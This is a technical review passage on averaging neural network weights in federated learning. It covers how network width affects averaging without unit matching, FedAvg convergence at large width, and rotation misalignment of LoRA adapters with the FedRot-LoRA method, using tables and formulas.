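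The aligned average compares better with the clients on loss than on accuracy. With five CIFAR-10 clients after 50 epochs, it had a loss of 1.64, against 1.82 for the average client, but an accuracy of 42.1%, against 47.7%. Averaging had made the network less confident in its predictions, including the wrong ones, and this lowered the loss.

These clients had IID data and trained separately to completion, so the experiment resembles one-shot merging. It does not measure how misaligned the clients' hidden units become during a FedAvg round.

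### Wide networks without matching

Ito and colleagues averaged pairs of independently trained networks without matching their units. As the networks became wider, the accuracy of the averaged network rose until it nearly equalled that of the originals. The following table gives the accuracy barrier (the accuracy lost when two networks are averaged with equal weight) for the widest networks. Each figure is the mean over three pairs, followed by the standard deviation.

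| Network | Data | Width | Without matching | With weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 16 times | 0.5 ± 0.2 points | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16 times | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 |

Matching appears to have made three of the four averages worse, but this is uncertain because there were only three pairs and the spreads were so large. Ito and colleagues also say that matching tends to reduce the barrier in their plots over all widths. Still, matching was clearly unnecessary at these widths. In another test, they put the units of both networks in random orders before averaging, and accuracy stayed high whatever the order.

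Because averaging shrinks the scores, Ito and colleagues corrected the loss by multiplying all scores by a constant before the softmax, which does not change the predicted classes or accuracy. They chose the constant on 20% of the test set and measured the loss on the other 80%. The loss barriers then fell to between 0.01 and 0.09. For VGG-11 and ResNet-20, they also recomputed the stored means and variances of batch normalization on training data, which can change predictions. A federated server would need data, or help from the clients, for both steps.

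### Why width can replace matching

Their explanation is that a wide average contains both networks side by side. Suppose that clients A and B each compute $f(x) = x$ with four hidden units, of which they use only two:

| | Hidden weights (output weights are the same) | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Client A | (1, −1, 0, 0) | $x$ |
| Client B | (0, 0, 1, −1) | $x$ |
| Average | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | $0.5x$ |

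No unit of A has its counterpart at the same position in B, but the averaged network still computes the right function, scaled by one half. With only two hidden units, averaging the two opposite orders gave zero. In the wider network, each client's units can occupy positions that the other client does not use.

In trained networks, this works if the cross terms nearly vanish and ReLU is nearly additive. Ito and colleagues found that both conditions hold better in wider networks and attributed this to low-rank weight matrices. Such a matrix responds to only a few directions of its input, and the activations of an unrelated network mostly lie in other directions. In the widest networks, most units also received inputs close to zero, and the few active units of one network were rarely in the same positions as those of the other.

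The low rank depends on training as well as width. The main experiments used a strong weight decay of 0.003. At 0.0001, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers at every width, and both conditions failed. With Sophia, a second-order optimizer, only the fully connected network on MNIST came close to a zero barrier, although Ito and colleagues did not retune the settings for Sophia.

Ito and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, that wide networks tolerate any change to their weights. They moved a trained network in a random direction, as far as the distance to another trained network, and the performance of wide networks hardly dropped. But a random step is spread over so many weights that it leaves the activations nearly unchanged, whereas two trained networks have quite different activations. Tolerance of random changes also would not explain why averaging shrinks the scores.

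Misordering does harm when units of different networks compete for the same positions and respond to one another's outputs, as in networks of ordinary width, but these results show that it is not enough to make averaging fail in every network. Matching and extra width also work against each other, because matching brings the two sets of weights close together, while the effect of width requires them to be nearly orthogonal. An incomplete match might lose the benefit of orthogonality without making the weights similar enough, which could be why matching did not help the widest networks.

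Few clients could use networks this wide. The number of weights grows with roughly the square of the width, so 16 times the width means about 256 times the weights in most layers. At its usual width, the fully connected network for MNIST has three hidden layers of 512 units and 0.9 million weights. At 16 times the width it has 141 million, or 563 MB at four bytes each. A client would need over nine minutes to upload it at the 1 MB/s that McMahan and colleagues assumed. The experiments also averaged only pairs of networks. In the idealized case, averaging ten networks with four layers of weights would shrink the scores to a thousandth of the ensemble's, and the layers would need room for ten sets of active units.

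### Width and a shared start

Width can help ordinary FedAvg for a different reason. In *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg*, Jian and Liu (2025) studied clients that start from the same weights and have non-IID data. They proved that the weighted mean distance between the clients' weights and their average is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width of the narrowest layer. Making every layer four times as wide halves this bound.

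In a very wide network, each weight has to move only slightly to change the output, and over such short distances the output is almost a linear function of the weights. For a linear function, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the outputs. Jian and Liu show that, in the limit of infinite width, FedAvg produces the same model as pooled gradient descent with the same number of steps, however much the clients' data differ.

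The same limit prevents units from changing places. As the network widens, the distances between starting weight vectors in the inner hidden layers stay roughly constant, while the distance any unit can move shrinks. In a wide enough network, no unit can move a quarter of the distance to its nearest neighbour, so matching by distance would leave every unit where it is. Width therefore reduces both drift and misalignment, and better results from wider clients would not show which one had caused the loss.

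The theorem assumes squared error, gradient descent on each client's full dataset and a learning rate inversely proportional to the width. Under these conditions, networks stay close to their random starting weights and barely develop new features, unlike most networks in practice. The wide networks of Ito and colleagues, by contrast, average well because their weights are far apart.

### Low-rank adapters

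For large language models, clients often train only a small addition to a pretrained model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained $d \times d$ weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns an update as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $A$ is $r \times d$, and the rank $r$ is small. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, a client trains and sends 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

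The two factors are not unique. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $R$,

$$(BR)(R^{-1}A) = BA$$

A hidden layer with ReLU has much less freedom, because the activation function between its two weight matrices acts on each unit separately and commutes only with reordering and positive rescaling. LoRA has no activation function between $A$ and $B$, so $R$ can also mix the $r$ coordinates. The value coordinates within an attention head can be mixed in the same way.

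The server usually averages $B$ and $A$ separately. The exact mean of the products $B_iA_i$ can have a rank of up to $r$ times the number of clients, so 50 clients with rank 4 could produce an update of rank 200, which no longer fits a rank-4 adapter. But the product of two averages is generally not the average of the products. For two clients, the error is

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} - \frac{B_1A_1+B_2A_2}{2} = -\tfrac14(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2)$$

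Starting the clients from the same factors does not prevent this. Suppose that $r = d = 1$ and both clients start from $B = A = 1$. One client moves to $B = 1.5$ and $A = 2$, whose product is 3, and the other moves to $B = 0.5$ and $A = 0$, whose product is 0. The mean of the products is 1.5, but the averaged factors are both 1, so their product is 1. The error disappears only if the clients have the same value for one of the factors. FFA-LoRA guarantees this by never training $A$, and RoLoRA does so by training $A$ and $B$ in alternate rounds.

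Some of the difference between the factors may be mere rotation, which has no effect on a client's own update. Let $r = d = 2$, let client 1 have $B = A = I$, and let client 2 have $B = R$ and $A = R^\top$, where $R$ is a rotation by the angle $\theta$. Both clients have the same update, $I$. Averaging their factors gives

$$\frac{I+R}{2}\cdot\frac{I+R^\top}{2} = \frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}\,I$$

The average keeps 99% of the update at 10 degrees, 85% at 45 degrees, half at 90 degrees and nothing at 180 degrees.

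Rotation is a continuous symmetry, unlike reordering. Two hidden units either keep their places or swap them, and a swap requires their weights to move a long way. A rotation can start with an arbitrarily small angle, so clients could become slightly misaligned in the first steps after a shared start and then diverge further. At rank $r = 4$ there are only 24 orders, while rotations vary continuously over $r(r-1)/2 = 6$ independent angles. Correcting a rotation is still easier than finding the right order in a deep network, because a formula gives the best rotation directly and the correction for one adapter does not affect the others.

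### Rotating adapters before averaging

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FedRot-LoRA*, have each client rotate its factors towards the previous global adapter before sending them:

1. The client trains $A_i$ and $B_i$, starting from the global factors $A_{\text{ref}}$ and $B_{\text{ref}}$.
2. In odd rounds, it finds the rotation $R$ that minimizes $\|R^\top A_i - A_{\text{ref}}\|^2$. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If $A_{\text{ref}}A_i^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$ is a singular value decomposition, the solution is $R = VU^\top$, apart from a sign correction that excludes reflections. In even rounds, the client aligns $B_i$ with $B_{\text{ref}}$ instead.
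3. It blends $R$ with the identity, using a weight $\lambda$ for $R$, and takes the nearest rotation to the result. This keeps a poor global adapter in the early rounds from causing large corrections.
4. It sends $B_iR$ and $R^\top A_i$, and the server averages each factor as usual.

The client's own update stays the same, and the messages do not get larger. The method also works with secure aggregation, because the rotation happens on the client and the server needs only sums.

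Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model, on five language-understanding tasks with non-IID data and rank 4. FlexLoRA, one of the methods they compared, averages the products exactly and then cuts the result back to rank 4.

| Clients | Separate averages | FFA-LoRA | RoLoRA | FlexLoRA | FedRot-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.1% | 84.5% | 88.6% | 87.0% | 89.3% |
| 10 | 83.6% | 82.6% | 87.9% | 79.7% | 88.2% |
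| 50 | 76.8% | 77.2% | 82.4% | 70.7% | 87.3% |

The advantage of rotation over separate averages grew from 2.2 points with three clients to 10.5 with 50. About two thirds of the 2.2 points came from a single task on which separate averaging was unstable. With Llama 3-8B, a larger language model, rotation raised the share of programming problems solved from 28.8% to 40.9%, though FFA-LoRA reached 38.5%. On school mathematics problems, the gain from 42.9% to 44.4% was within the spread between runs.

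Two controls support the explanation. When each client applied a random rotation before averaging, accuracy on MNLI, a task with three classes, fell to 31.8%, no better than guessing. The rotations left each client's update unchanged, so rotation alone can make averaging fail, just as shuffling hidden units can. Rescaling the factors by a single number gave 86.5%, compared with 86.6% without alignment and 87.6% when rotation was used for alignment. The error from averaging the factors separately also fell, by a factor of 9 to 27 depending on the task.

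Other results fit less well with the idea that rotation is the main problem. If it were, correcting it against one factor should have helped at least a little, but aligning only $A$ in every round, or only $B$, did worse than no alignment on all three tasks tested. On SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was about 88% with either version and 95.3% without alignment. Aligning by rotation improved MNLI accuracy by 1.6 points with nearly IID data and by 1.0 with the more uneven split at $\alpha = 0.5$, so these results show no sign that uneven data cause more of the misalignment.

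FlexLoRA provides another test because it multiplies the factors before averaging, which removes every effect of $R$. Yet it was less accurate than averaging the factors separately, with both 10 and 50 clients. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods of this kind introduce approximation errors through repeated matrix decompositions. These errors may reduce accuracy more than the misalignment would have.

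Clients also differ in ways that no rotation can correct. In *Align Before Aggregation*, Qiao, Cao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with eight clients and compared the row space of each client's $A$ with that of the global adapter. Their score is the mean cosine of the angles between the two spaces, which is 1 if the spaces coincide. Replacing $A$ with $R^{-1}A$ does not change its row space, so rotation does not affect the score. After ten rounds, the median score was well below 1 even when all clients used the same rank, and many scores were below 0.5 when the ranks differed strongly. The clients' adapters had therefore come to use different directions of the input.
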